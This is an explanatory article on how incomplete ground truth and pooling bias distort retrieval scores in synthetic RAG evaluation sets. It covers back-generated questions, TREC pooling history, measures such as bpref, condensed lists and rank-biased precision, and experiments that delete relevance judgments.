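# Incomplete ground truth and pooling bias in synthetic AI evaluation datasets

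## How an evaluation comes to accept only one passage

Many AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the results to a language model, which writes the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. To test the search step, a developer needs questions and a record of which passages answer them. The cheapest way to get both is to have a language model write a question from a passage and then record that passage as the correct evidence. The recorded passage is the *gold passage*, the question is a *back-generated question*, and an evaluation that credits only the gold passage uses *single-gold scoring*. If another passage in the collection also answers the question, the record has a gap, which researchers in information retrieval (the study of search systems) call *incompleteness*. A system that retrieves that other passage instead of the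 gold passage is marked wrong even though the passage answers the question.

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters react to glucose but not to other sugars, such as sucrose. A search system returned five documents, and the second answers the question: the meter uses the enzyme glucose oxidase and is therefore "very specific for only D-glucose". The benchmark labels this document a negative, even though the same passage appears word for word in the gold document, which the search did not return. None of the five documents therefore counts as correct, and the retrieval score for this question is zero. An evaluator who uses these labels to decide whether the language model had enough information to answer will then mark a correct answer as wrong and a refusal to answer as right. A *false miss* is a valid result,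 like this one, that scores as a failure because the ground truth does not list it.

The glucose question was expanded from a forum post for the benchmark, so it isn't strictly back-generated. It is scored the same way as back-generated questions, but back-generation makes the gap more likely.

### Writing a question backwards from a passage

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The benchmark has 500 questions over about 512,000 synthetic documents from an invented company, including chat threads, emails, support tickets and meeting transcripts. For 360 of the questions, the procedure starts from a single document.

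1. A script draws a document from the collection.
2. A language model reads it and writes a question. The prompt includes examples of good and bad questions and warns against copying long phrases, because a search for the exact words would then find the document at once.
3. A validation step throws out questions that do not fit their type. If a question should require distant parts of one long document, for instance, it fails when a single stretch of text answers it.
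4. The model writes a reference answer and splits it into separate facts, which later serve to grade the answers of the systems under test.
5. The document's identifier goes into the file as gold.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, filter more strictly. They cut annual reports, patents, the US Code and Wikipedia articles into chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), had a model extract single facts from each chunk, and had GPT-5 write ten candidate questions for each set of one to four facts. A smaller model then checked whether each question made sense without referring to the document's layout, avoided giving away the answer, asked for exactly what the facts supply, was clear, and could be answered from those facts alone. They discarded any question that failed one of these checks. Of 4,800 sets of facts, 2,418 yielded a usable question. One example is the question of whose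 accounts Meta Platforms includes in its consolidated financial statements.

Losing half the attempts looks strict, and for its purpose it is. But all five checks compare the question with the facts it came from, and none of them involves a look at the rest of the collection. Meta's sentence about its accounts is standard accounting language, and the collection covers annual reports from two years, so a second copy is likely. Cho and Lee state the problem formally. If a model writes question q from passage P<sub>i</sub>, then P<sub>i</sub> contains the answer by construction, but nothing rules out a passage P<sub>j</sub>, with j ≠ i, that contains it too. (They search for such repeats in a separate step and add them to the gold set.)

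How often a fact appears in more than one chunk depends heavily on the documents. Cho and Lee took the best-ranked facts of each chunk and found the same fact in a different chunk for 63.2% of them in the financial reports, 49.7% in the patents, 25.1% in the US Code and 1.4% in Wikipedia. A developer who tries the method on encyclopedia articles may therefore never notice a problem that would probably be noticeable in a company's own files.

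Sun and colleagues concede that some unrelated document might answer a question written in this way "equally well or better". They expect this to happen in a collection of half a million documents, so they added a correction step.

### Test collections and pooling

The practice of accepting only one document per question is older than language models. In 1958 Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, began a comparison of four schemes for indexing a library. He asked each document's author to formulate the question that had prompted the work. A scheme succeeded if a search with it found that author's document, the "source document". Cleverdon chose this method to avoid having people judge which documents were relevant, because earlier panels of judges had found it very hard to agree.

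*On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) lists the three objections that critics raised. They said that the questions might be unrealistic, that finding the source document is not a good test of a search, and that the resulting measure covers only *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and not *precision*, the share of the documents found that are relevant. All three objections apply to single-gold scoring today, when a language model writes the questions instead of an author. Cleverdon's second project, which ran until 1966, still got its questions from authors, but he removed the source documents from the collection and had judges decide which of the remaining documents were relevant.

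That second project established the form of what researchers now call a *test collection*, which consists of a set of documents, a set of information needs (known as topics), and *relevance judgments*, which are recorded decisions about whether a document answers a topic. The full set of judgments is called the *qrels*. One sample topic in *Test Collections*, lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), is petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands, and it excludes documents on exploration in continental South America. The same slides define a document as relevant if it contains anything one would use in writing a report on the topic, so most topics have many relevant documents.

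The builders of the first collections aimed to judge every document for every topic, so that no system would lose credit for finding a good document that nobody had judged. Cleverdon held that completeness mattered more than the number of topics. Accounts differ on how close he came to it. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, write that people judged everything. Robertson writes that candidates were selected by manual search and citation links, and that people argued a lot afterwards about what the selection had missed. The Cranfield collection held only 1,400 documents. Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, considers complete judging infeasible beyond ten or twenty thousand documents. The last attempt he knew of, in 1998, covered 60 topics and 43,000 documents. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 500 questions and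 512,000 documents, so judging it completely would require about 256 million decisions.

Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a way around this in 1975. Researchers at the time kept reusing small collections designed for other people's experiments, and the two wanted to replace them with a larger, shared, "ideal" collection. Because nobody could judge a large collection in full, they suggested *pooling*, which means running a variety of search methods on each topic, taking the top results of every method, and judging only the union. British funding was not enough to build the collection, and the plan went unused until the United States adopted it in 1992 for TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference.

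In TREC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sends out documents and topics. Each participating group sends back a *run*, the ranked results of one system for all topics, usually with a limit of 1,000 documents per topic. For each topic, NIST merges the top 100 documents from each run and removes duplicates to form the *pool*. The number of documents taken from each run is the pool's *depth*. Assessors judge every document in the pool. All other documents stay *unjudged*, and scoring treats them as not relevant. The main attraction of TREC is that, years later, another group can download the documents, the topics and the assessors' judgments (the *qrels*) and score a new system without any further judging.

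Soboroff, who works at NIST, says the assumption that unjudged documents are not relevant is untrue. Experience suggests, however, that a deep pool drawn from good and sufficiently varied runs contains enough of the relevant documents to evaluate systems fairly, including systems that did not contribute to it. Robertson adds that people should do some of the searches and that the collection cannot be too big. These conditions do not always hold, and Buckley and colleagues found a TREC pool that favoured documents containing the words of the topic's title. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) still gives unjudged passages a gain of zero when it scores TREC runs.

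A back-generated evaluation set still counts unjudged documents as wrong, but it doesn't pool results from search systems for judging. The generator marks one passage as correct for each question before any search system has run, so every other document in the collection is unjudged and counts as wrong.

### What the scores measure

Five measures account for most of the numbers in this literature. In the table, "relevant" means relevant according to the qrels.

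| Measure | What it gives for one question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at k | 1 if any relevant passage is among the first k results, otherwise 0 | Relevant passage at rank 4: 1 for k = 5, 0 for k = 3 |
| Recall at k | Share of all relevant passages that are among the first k results | 2 of 4 relevant passages in the top ten: 0.5 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage | First relevant passage at rank 4: 0.25 |
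| Average precision | Precision at the rank of each relevant passage, averaged over all relevant passages, with 0 for any that the system did not return | Two relevant passages, at ranks 1 and 4: (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75 |
| nDCG at k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) | Relevance grades of the first k results, each divided by log<sub>2</sub>(rank + 1), added up and divided by the sum for the best possible order | One relevant passage, at rank 4: 1 / log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 0.43 |

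Evaluators then average each score over all questions, so reciprocal rank becomes mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and average precision becomes mean average precision (MAP). RAG papers use metric names inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) defines recall at k as the proportion of queries with a relevant document in the top k, which is the hit rate, while *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) lists recall and hit rate as separate measures.

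With a single gold passage, the confusion does no harm, because every measure depends only on that passage's rank, r. If r is at most k, hit rate and recall are both 1, reciprocal rank and average precision are both 1/r, and nDCG is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(r + 1). If the gold passage is not in the list, every measure is zero, whatever else the system found, so switching measures would not have raised the score on the glucose question.

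The measures behave differently when a query has more than one relevant passage. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* that precision depends only on the labels of the documents a system returned, whereas recall, average precision and nDCG also divide by a quantity that depends on every document labeled relevant. Adding a correct label can therefore lower a score. For example, a system that found the only known relevant passage has a recall of 1, but if someone then labels a second passage as relevant and the system did not return it, recall drops to 0.5.

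### Faults that look alike

When a failed question has something wrong with its ground truth, the fault may be any of four kinds. They need different repairs, but people tend to confuse them.

The glucose question is a case of missing gold, where the recorded passage is right but another right passage was not recorded. Wrong gold means that the recorded passage does not contain the answer. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of both for MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDF files whose evidence pages people had marked by hand. In the paper's test sample, 30 of 154 questions (19.5%) had an exact restatement of a required fact outside the gold. In 12 of 220 questions (5.5%), the gold pages were wrong, for instance because an annotator had entered the printed page number instead of the file's page number. Filling in missing gold can only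 raise a hit rate, but correcting wrong gold can also lower it, since some systems may have earned credit for returning a useless page.

Pooling bias depends on which relevant documents are missing from the judgments, rather than how many. Buckley and colleagues call a collection biased when its judgments are a non-random sample of the truly relevant documents, so that it may rank some class of systems unfairly. Even a few missing documents can bias a collection badly if they are the ones that a new kind of system is good at finding, whereas missing half need not cause bias if the loss affects all systems equally. Kochergin and Konovalov report that the organisers of MTRAG, a benchmark of conversational questions, acknowledge incompleteness and bias separately: their annotators probably missed relevant passages, and the data probably favour ELSER, the search system that helped to build the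 set.

Unrepresentative questions are another problem, and further judging can't fix it. Soboroff asks that topics be a sample of what users would want to know. He recalls a TREC web task for which several people independently wrote medical topics that were all answered by the same handful of medical sites, so the organisers allowed at most one medical topic. When questions are generated from documents, they reflect which documents were sampled rather than what users need. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, internal wiki pages make up 1% of the documents but serve as gold documents for 24% of the questions that have any. That share may or may not be close to what employees actually look up.

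How much a fault matters depends on what the evaluation is used for. Suppose two systems deserve hit rates of 0.80 and 0.70. If false misses lower both scores by 0.10, the systems still rank in the right order, so the scores can be used to choose between them but not to judge whether the better one is good enough to deploy. If false misses lower the better system's score by 0.15 and the other's by 0.02, the scores become 0.65 and 0.68, and the worse system ranks first. Retrieval researchers have mostly cared about order. A NIST slide summarizes their position: since test collections are used only to compare runs, researchers "don't need complete judgments, just need unbiased judgments".

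Nelson and colleagues found that scores can change substantially while the ranking of systems stays broadly similar. They scored 11 search systems on four benchmarks twice, once with the published human labels and once with labels from a language model, which counted more documents as relevant. The model's labels raised nDCG by an average of 0.1% to 51%, depending on the benchmark, yet the two rankings of the systems correlated at between 0.69 and 0.95. They call the shift approximately uniform across systems, which is generous given that it varied by up to 12.8 percentage points between systems on one benchmark. Variation that large could easily reverse the order of two systems whose scores are a point or two apart.

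## What missing labels do to a score, and the measures designed to resist them

Whether false misses put the wrong system first depends on simple arithmetic. Take a single-gold evaluation that reports a hit rate, and assume that every gold passage really does answer its question. Let *T* be the share of questions for which a system returns at least one passage that answers the question, labelled or not. Let *u* be the share for which it returns such a passage but not the gold one. These are the false misses, so

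observed score = *T* − *u*

Now suppose that system B is truly better than system A. B still gets the lower score whenever

*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>A</sub> > *T*<sub>B</sub> − *T*<sub>A</sub>

For example, suppose A has a true hit rate of 80% and an observed rate of 70%, while B has a true rate of 85% and an observed rate of 65%. A has false misses on 10% of the questions and B on 20%. B's true rate is 5 points higher, but because its false-miss rate is 10 points higher, its observed rate is 5 points lower than A's.

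A better system often has more false misses simply because it finds more valid passages, but that alone doesn't swap the ranking. If both systems lose the same fraction of their successes, both scores shrink in proportion and the order stays the same. A loses 10 of its 80 points, or one eighth. If B also lost one eighth, it would score about 74% and rank first, but it loses nearly a quarter and ranks second. A swap therefore requires that a larger share of B's successes than of A's rest on unlabelled passages, which can happen when the two systems find different kinds of passages. In long PDF files where a second page repeated the evidence, Yuan and colleagues found that crediting the repeats raised the scores of four search systems by 13.0 to 23.9 points.

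### A swap on a TREC collection

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report a reversal of this kind in *Rank1*. Rank1 is a reranker, a model that reorders the results of an earlier search, and it writes out its reasoning about each passage before deciding whether the passage is relevant. The team compared three sizes of Rank1 with three older rerankers on DL19, a TREC collection from 2019, with each model reordering the same 100 passages per query. Rank1 did much worse than expected, and the team noticed that many of its top results had no relevance judgment. They then labelled the unjudged passages in the top ten, and those where a model and the existing label disagreed.

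| Reranker | nDCG at 10, original labels | nDCG at 10, new labels | Top-ten results with a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA-13B | 77.2 | 76.9 | 96.1% |
| RankLLaMA-7B | 76.2 | 76.9 | 96.1% |
| MonoT5-3B | 72.0 | 74.8 | 91.2% |
| Rank1-7B | 66.1 | 78.6 | 83.5% |
| Rank1-32B | 66.0 | 80.1 | 81.9% |
| Rank1-14B | 64.8 | 77.6 | 82.3% |

With the original labels, every Rank1 model is below every older one. With the new labels, every Rank1 model is above them. nDCG isn't a hit rate, but the same subtraction works if *u* stands for the points that a system loses to the faulty labels. RankLLaMA-7B lost 0.7 points and Rank1-32B lost 14.1. The difference in *u* is therefore 13.4 points, far more than the 3.2 points by which Rank1-32B is ahead on the new labels. (RankLLaMA-13B went down slightly, since extra labels can also lower an nDCG score.)

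The team that built Rank1 also did the relabelling, so an independent repeat would be useful. They also changed some existing labels, so unjudged passages may not account for the whole shift. Still, the last column is strong evidence that unjudged passages contributed to it. About 4% of RankLLaMA's top results had no judgment, compared with about 18% for the larger Rank1 models, and most of the unjudged passages turned out to be relevant.

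On a pooled collection, a low share of judged results in that column is a reason to doubt the score. The column doesn't help under single-gold scoring, because at most one of the top ten results has a label, whatever the system.

### Why the problem grows as systems improve

A system's observed failures consist of its real failures, 1 − *T*, and its false misses, *u*. The share of false misses among them is therefore

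*u* / (1 − *T* + *u*)

Suppose false misses affect 5% of all questions. They then make up 11% of the observed failures for a system that truly succeeds on 60% of questions, 20% for one that succeeds on 80%, 50% at a success rate of 95%, and 83% at 99%. This calculation holds the false-miss rate, *u*, fixed, which probably understates the share for better systems, since a system that finds more valid passages has more chances to find unlabelled ones. The title of Kochergin and Konovalov's paper, *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, refers to this problem.

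This matters to a developer who reads through failures to decide what to fix. Nearly every failure from a weak system is real, but with a strong system the developer may spend half the time on answers that were right. It also limits what a leaderboard can show. If two systems have true hit rates of 99% and 97%, 2 extra points of false misses for the better system will hide the difference, and any more will reverse the ranking.

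Measures that depend on rank lose points even when the gold passage is in the results. Imagine a perfect ranker and a question that *m* passages answer equally well, of which one has a label. The ranker puts all *m* passages in the first *m* places. If their order has nothing to do with which one has the label, the gold passage is equally likely to be at rank 1, 2, and so on down to *m*. The expected reciprocal rank is then

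(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*m*) / *m*

For *m* = 2 this is 0.75, for *m* = 5 it is 0.46 and for *m* = 10 it is 0.29. A perfect ranker therefore scores only 0.75 if every question has one unlabelled duplicate. A much worse system would score higher, at 0.80, if it put the gold passage first on 80% of the questions and returned nothing useful on the rest.

Such sparse labels are also common outside synthetic data. SciFact, a widely used test of searching for evidence on scientific claims, has 300 queries, 5,183 documents and only 339 positive labels. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) calls all other query-document pairs "nonpositive", because a missing label does not show that a document is irrelevant. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) reports that 94% of the nearly seven thousand queries in the development set of MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries,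 have a single known relevant passage. The MS MARCO leaderboards use mean reciprocal rank.

*Shallow pooling for sparse labels* reports that the top results of modern rankers often looked better than the labelled passages. Crowdworkers compared the two for each query, without relying on the labels, and preferred the top result of an existing neural ranker more often than the labelled passage. A system that always put the labelled passage first would have a perfect score of 1, yet people would still tend to prefer the existing ranker's top result. The paper calls this ranker "better than perfect". The assumption that the *m* passages are equally good, made above to keep the sum simple, can therefore be generous to the labelled one.

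### Questions that repeat their source's wording

That calculation also assumed that a ranker's order has nothing to do with which passage has the label. Back-generated questions may violate this assumption, because a model that writes a question while looking at a passage is likely to reuse some of the passage's words, and search systems differ in how much those words matter. *BM25*, the standard method of keyword search, scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. *Dense retrieval* uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are most similar to the query's, so it can match "bad guy" with "villain".

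When two passages state the same fact in different words and a question is written from the first, BM25 tends to rank the first passage above the second. Dense retrieval may find both and rank either one first about equally often. On such questions BM25's reciprocal rank approaches 1 while dense retrieval's stays closer to 0.75, although both systems found two right answers. In the model, the question's borrowed wording gives keyword search a lower *u*.

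It can also give keyword search a higher *T*, and extra labelling can't correct that. A question that shares words with its source is easier for BM25 than the question a real user would have typed. The results in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) are consistent with this. The paper compared BM25 with a new dense system on five sets of questions about Wikipedia, counting a success if any of the top 20 passages contained the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, BM25 succeeded on 59.1% and the dense system on 78.4%. BM25 won only on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, and SQuAD's annotators had written their questions while looking at a paragraph. Because the test accepted any passage containing the answer, missing labels can't explain much of the difference. Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that BM25 won on SQuAD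 partly because of the shared words and partly because the questions come from only about 500 articles, which makes SQuAD poor training data for a dense system.

A more direct test is to reword the queries while keeping their source passages the same. In *FormBench* (2026), a benchmark for searching patents on chemical formulations, a language model generated each query from a passage. A second model then rewrote 1,500 of the queries in up to three rounds. The share of a query's vocabulary that also occurs in its source passage, with rare words weighted more heavily, fell from 0.687 to 0.264. BM25's score fell by 77%, moving it from third place to sixth, while the scores of the six neural systems fell by 43% to 52%. Even among the original queries, BM25 scored 0.19 on the quarter with the least shared vocabulary and 0.51 on the quarter with the most.

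The neural systems also lost points, which shows that the rewriting did more than remove an unfair advantage. *FormBench* acknowledges that nobody has checked whether the rewritten queries still mean the same thing, so part of the drop may come from lost information. BM25 lost roughly 25 to 34 percentage points more than the neural systems did, and that difference is a better estimate than its total loss of how much it relied on matching words.

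*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) removed generated queries that overlapped too much with their evidence and paraphrased the rest. To check the filters, it measured how often BM25 ranked a gold passage first, and treated a low rate as proof that they had worked. But when labels are missing, the rate can also be low because BM25 ranked a different valid passage first. The check therefore doesn't distinguish questions that are hard for keyword search from questions with several right answers.

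Hiding the passage from the model that writes the question doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) studied 77,004 queries that eight language models wrote for 100 search tasks. In three of the five prompt conditions, the models saw only a short description of what a user wanted to know. One description involved a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model's query mentioned prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms that no human searcher had used for that task and that a user would probably learn from the results. Across all conditions, 7.4% of the specific concepts in the queries were of this kind. None of the prompts eliminated them, but filtering the finished queries removed 99%.

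Their results also suggest that such terms do limited damage overall. The terms explained less than 2% of the variation in evaluation results, and people who checked a sample of the flagged concepts confirmed only about two thirds of them. However, the queries were mostly written without sight of a document, and a model given the gold passage can copy far more.

Some wins for keyword search are real. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), BM25 stayed ahead of dense retrieval even after the researchers paraphrased the questions, scoring 63.9% against 51.8% in one setting and 60.1% against 49.9% in another. The paper's explanation is that questions about a company's documents contain exact terms, while the misleading documents in the test are similar in meaning but factually wrong. Names, product codes and ticket numbers stay the same when a question is paraphrased, and real users type them too. A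 developer who sees BM25 win on back-generated questions therefore can't tell from the score alone whether it is the better system for their use.

### Three measures for incomplete judgments

Retrieval researchers have designed measures for incomplete judgments. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) lists three ways to treat an unjudged document: count it as not relevant, remove it from the ranking, or leave it in and report a range of possible scores. The first is by far the most common. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey, calls it "perhaps too pessimistic" but finds the opposite assumption suspect too. It adds that the measures below were not yet widely used.

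*Bpref*, short for binary preference, comes from Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*. They observed that average precision depends only on where the relevant documents are, so it treats a document that an assessor rejected exactly like one that nobody has seen. Bpref uses judged documents only. It measures how often a system ranks a *judged negative*, a document that an assessor has examined and found not relevant, above a relevant one. For a topic with *R* known relevant documents,

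bpref = (1/*R*) · Σ<sub>r</sub> (1 − (number of *n* ranked above *r*) / *R*)

Here *r* runs over the relevant documents that the system returned, and *n* stands for the first *R* judged negatives in its ranking. A relevant document gets full credit if no judged negative is above it and none if *R* of them are. A relevant document that the system did not return gets no credit. Unjudged documents are not in the formula, so adding them to a ranking leaves the score unchanged. When Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgments at random, the order of systems changed less under bpref than under average precision.

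With one or two relevant documents, the formula compares only a few pairs, so it is very coarse. For that case, Buckley and Voorhees used a variant, bpref-10, that counts the first 10 + *R* judged negatives and divides by 10 + *R* instead of *R*.

Tetsuya Sakai proposed *condensed lists* in 2007 as an alternative to bpref. The evaluator deletes every unjudged document from the ranking, moves the rest up and computes an ordinary measure, such as average precision, on what remains. The main difference from bpref is that the top of the list gets more weight. Suppose a topic has ten relevant documents, and the condensed list starts with a judged negative followed by a relevant document. In average precision, the relevant document loses half of its credit, because precision at rank 2 is one half. In bpref it loses one tenth.

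*Rank-biased precision*, or RBP, is the work of Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel, who introduced it in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008). It starts from a simple picture of a user who reads the first result and then, after each result, goes on to the next with probability *p* or stops. The parameter *p* is the user's persistence, and the average number of results read is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 for *p* = 0.5 and 5 for *p* = 0.8. With *r*<sub>i</sub> equal to 1 if the document at rank *i* is relevant and 0 otherwise,

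RBP = (1 − *p*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> *r*<sub>i</sub> · *p*<sup>i−1</sup>

The weights of all ranks add up to 1. An unjudged document at rank *i* could add at most (1 − *p*)*p*<sup>i−1</sup> to the score, and the sum of these amounts over all unjudged ranks is the *residual*. The evaluator reports the score as a range, from its value if every unjudged document is irrelevant to its value if every one is relevant.

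Average precision and nDCG don't allow such a simple range. In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, Lu, Moffat and Culpepper divide measures into those that compare a ranking with the best possible one and those that add up what a user gets from it. Measures of the first kind depend on the total number of relevant documents, so a new label can move them in either direction. RBP is of the second kind, so finding another relevant document can't lower its score. RBP scores are harder to interpret, though. With *p* = 0.8 and only one relevant document in the collection, the highest possible score is 0.2, which a system gets by ranking that document first.

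A short ranking shows how the measures differ. A system returns five documents, whose labels from rank 1 to rank 5 are unjudged, judged negative, relevant, unjudged and relevant. The collection has no other known relevant documents, so *R* is 2. The last two columns show the scores if an assessor then judges the document at rank 1.

| Measure | As labelled | Rank 1 turns out relevant | Rank 1 turns out not relevant |
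|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, unjudged counted as not relevant | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Bpref | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Average precision on the condensed list | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| RBP with *p* = 0.8 | 0.21 to 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.84 | 0.21 to 0.64 |

For bpref as labelled, each relevant document has one judged negative above it and scores 1 − 1/2. The condensed list contains a negative followed by two relevant documents, so its score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2. For RBP, the relevant documents at ranks 3 and 5 contribute 0.128 and 0.082. The residual is 0.63, of which 0.33 comes from the ranks after the fifth.

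Until the unknown document is judged, ordinary average precision treats it as irrelevant. Bpref and the condensed list give a score between the two possible outcomes, which is reasonable when nothing is known about the document, but a reader who sees only "0.50" can't tell that one more judgment could move it to 0.78 or to zero. The RBP range shows that uncertainty, and on real data it can be uncomfortably wide. *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020* (2020), one team's account of its entries in a search task on COVID-19 research, plots the lower and upper score for each topic after assessors had judged only the top seven documents of a run. On many topics the two scores are far apart, even with *p* = 0.5, which puts three quarters of the weight on the first two results.

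### One gold passage and no judged negatives

The assessors in the example had looked at both relevant and irrelevant documents. A back-generated evaluation set has one positive label per question and no negative ones. The table shows the score each measure gives on such a set for different ranks of the gold passage.

| Position of the gold passage | Reciprocal rank | Bpref | Average precision on the condensed list | RBP with *p* = 0.8 |
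|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 to 1 |
| Rank 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.128 to 1 |
| Rank 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.000 to 1 |
| Not returned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Bpref counts the judged negatives ranked above the gold passage. There are none, so the gold passage gets full credit at any rank. Condensing the list removes everything except the gold passage, which moves up to first place. Both measures therefore reduce to the hit rate over the full list, which shows only whether the system returned the gold passage at all. A system that returns 1,000 results will do very well on it. Neither measure corrects a false miss, because both leave out unjudged documents, including valid ones. A system that finds another valid passage but not the gold one still gets zero, as in the glucose example.

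Buckley and Voorhees state that bpref is valid if, at a given rank of a given system, relevant and irrelevant documents are equally likely to have been judged. They thought this assumption reasonable for systems similar to those behind the pool, but less certain for a good new system that finds documents for different reasons. Bpref fails here because back-generation violates the assumption completely. The only judged document is always relevant.

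RBP also fails, but more informatively, because its residual shows how much of the score is unknown. With the gold passage at rank 3, the guaranteed part of the score is 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128 and the residual is 0.872, so the true value could be anything from 0.128 to 1. If one system puts the gold passage first on every question and another never returns it, their ranges are 0.2 to 1 and 0 to 1. These ranges accurately reflect what one label per question can prove when nothing else is known, but RBP alone can't establish which system is better.

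An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming something about the unjudged documents. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, gives each one the same probability *q* of being relevant and derives the mean and spread of the resulting score over a set of queries. For the gold passage at rank 3, the expected score is 0.128 + 0.872*q*, or 0.22 if one unjudged document in ten is relevant. However, the evaluator has to choose *q*, and a single value may not suit every system. In the DL19 test, Weller and colleagues found that 86.8% of the unjudged passages in the top results of Rank1-14B were relevant, against 70.6% for the larger RankLLaMA model. Using one value for both would still leave Rank1 with too low a score, though the error would be smaller than if all unjudged passages were counted as irrelevant.

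### The labels that these measures need

Bpref and condensed lists need judged negatives, which some collections routinely include. *Structure-Preserving Graph Contrastive Learning for Mathematical Information Retrieval* (2026) still uses bpref to evaluate a formula search engine, on data labeled from 0 to 4. One version of the score counts only formulas labeled 0 as negatives, while the other counts all those labeled below 3.

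*Hard negatives* are a risky source of negatives for synthetic evaluation sets. They are passages that a search system ranks highly for a question but that have no positive label, and they are standard training material. Developers can collect them without judging them, but a passage that ranks highly is more likely than most to contain the answer. When Weller and colleagues asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about hard negatives for MS MARCO, it classified about 80% of them as relevant, and the researchers thought it was probably right about many of these. Kochergin and Konovalov examined the passages behind the false misses of a strong search system called Fusion. In 41% of cases, the evidence was a document that the benchmark's builders had mined as a hard negative for the same question. If such documents were used as negatives in bpref, the measure would penalise a system for ranking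 right answers above the gold passage.

Negative labels are much more reliable when a person has checked the passage. MTRAG, the benchmark of conversational questions, records which passages its annotators saw and rejected. Kochergin and Konovalov showed these to a language model one at a time, and it classified 8% of them as answering the question, compared with 59% of the gold passages. Of 109 false misses by a dense retriever on MTRAG, only one depended entirely on passages that annotators had rejected.

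Even reliable negatives fix only part of the problem, though. Suppose an assessor looks at the two passages above a gold passage at rank 3 and rejects both. Bpref falls from 1 to 0, because one judged negative removes all credit when *R* = 1. Bpref-10 falls to 0.82, and reciprocal rank on the condensed list falls to 0.33. RBP's range shrinks to between 0.128 and 0.64. These scores now reflect the ranking. But if the assessor had found that one of the two passages answers the question, that passage should be added to the gold set, which only a new positive label can do. Removing false misses requires judging the unlabelled results that systems return, because no formula can remove them using the gold passage alone.

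The number of judgments this takes depends on the measure. For RBP with *p* = 0.8, judging the first five results of every question leaves a residual of 0.33, and judging the first ten leaves 0.11. A hit rate needs fewer judgments, because a question on which the system returned the gold passage is already a success, so only the failures need checking. Suppose systems A and B from the start of this section had been scored on 500 questions with five results each. A would have 150 observed failures and B 175, so an assessor would have to read at most 1,625 passages to learn both true hit rates. The assessor would read fewer if the systems returned some of the same passages, and fewer still by judging only a random sample of the failures and estimating *u* from it.

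## Experiments that delete known judgments

Retrieval researchers can study missing labels without judging more documents. They take a thoroughly judged collection, hide some of the labels, score the same runs again and compare the results with those from the full set. Hiding labels at random makes the judgments incomplete without favouring any system. To test for pooling bias, researchers instead hide the labels of documents that only one team found, which shows how that team would have scored if its runs had not been in the judging pool.

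Most of these studies report Kendall's τ between the ranking of systems before and after the deletion. If no systems are tied,

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of systems in opposite order / all pairs)

A τ of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs have swapped, and a τ of 0.8 means that 10% have. By convention, Buckley and Voorhees treat two rankings as equivalent above 0.9 and as noticeably different below 0.8. A single system can still move many places between rankings that count as equivalent. NIST judged its COVID-19 search task in rounds, and Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections* compares the rankings of the first round's runs before and after the second round added judgments. For precision in the top five results, τ was 0.945, yet one run moved by 33 places.

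### Deleting judgments at random

Buckley and Voorhees ran the best-known random deletion experiment in the paper that introduced bpref. They used the TREC-8, TREC-10 and TREC-12 collections, with between 73 and 124 runs each. The average topic had 95, 67 and 61 known relevant documents respectively. For every topic, they shuffled the relevant documents and the judged negatives separately, then kept the first 90% of each list, the first 80%, and so on down to 1%. They always kept at least one relevant document and ten judged negatives.

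As labels disappeared, average precision fell steadily, while bpref-10 (the variant for topics with few relevant documents) rose slowly. An example shows why they differ. Suppose a system ranks a topic's four relevant documents in the first four places, so its average precision is 1. If the labels at ranks 1 and 3 disappear, only the documents at ranks 2 and 4 still count as relevant, and average precision drops to (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.5. Bpref stays at 1 because no document judged nonrelevant ranks above either of them.

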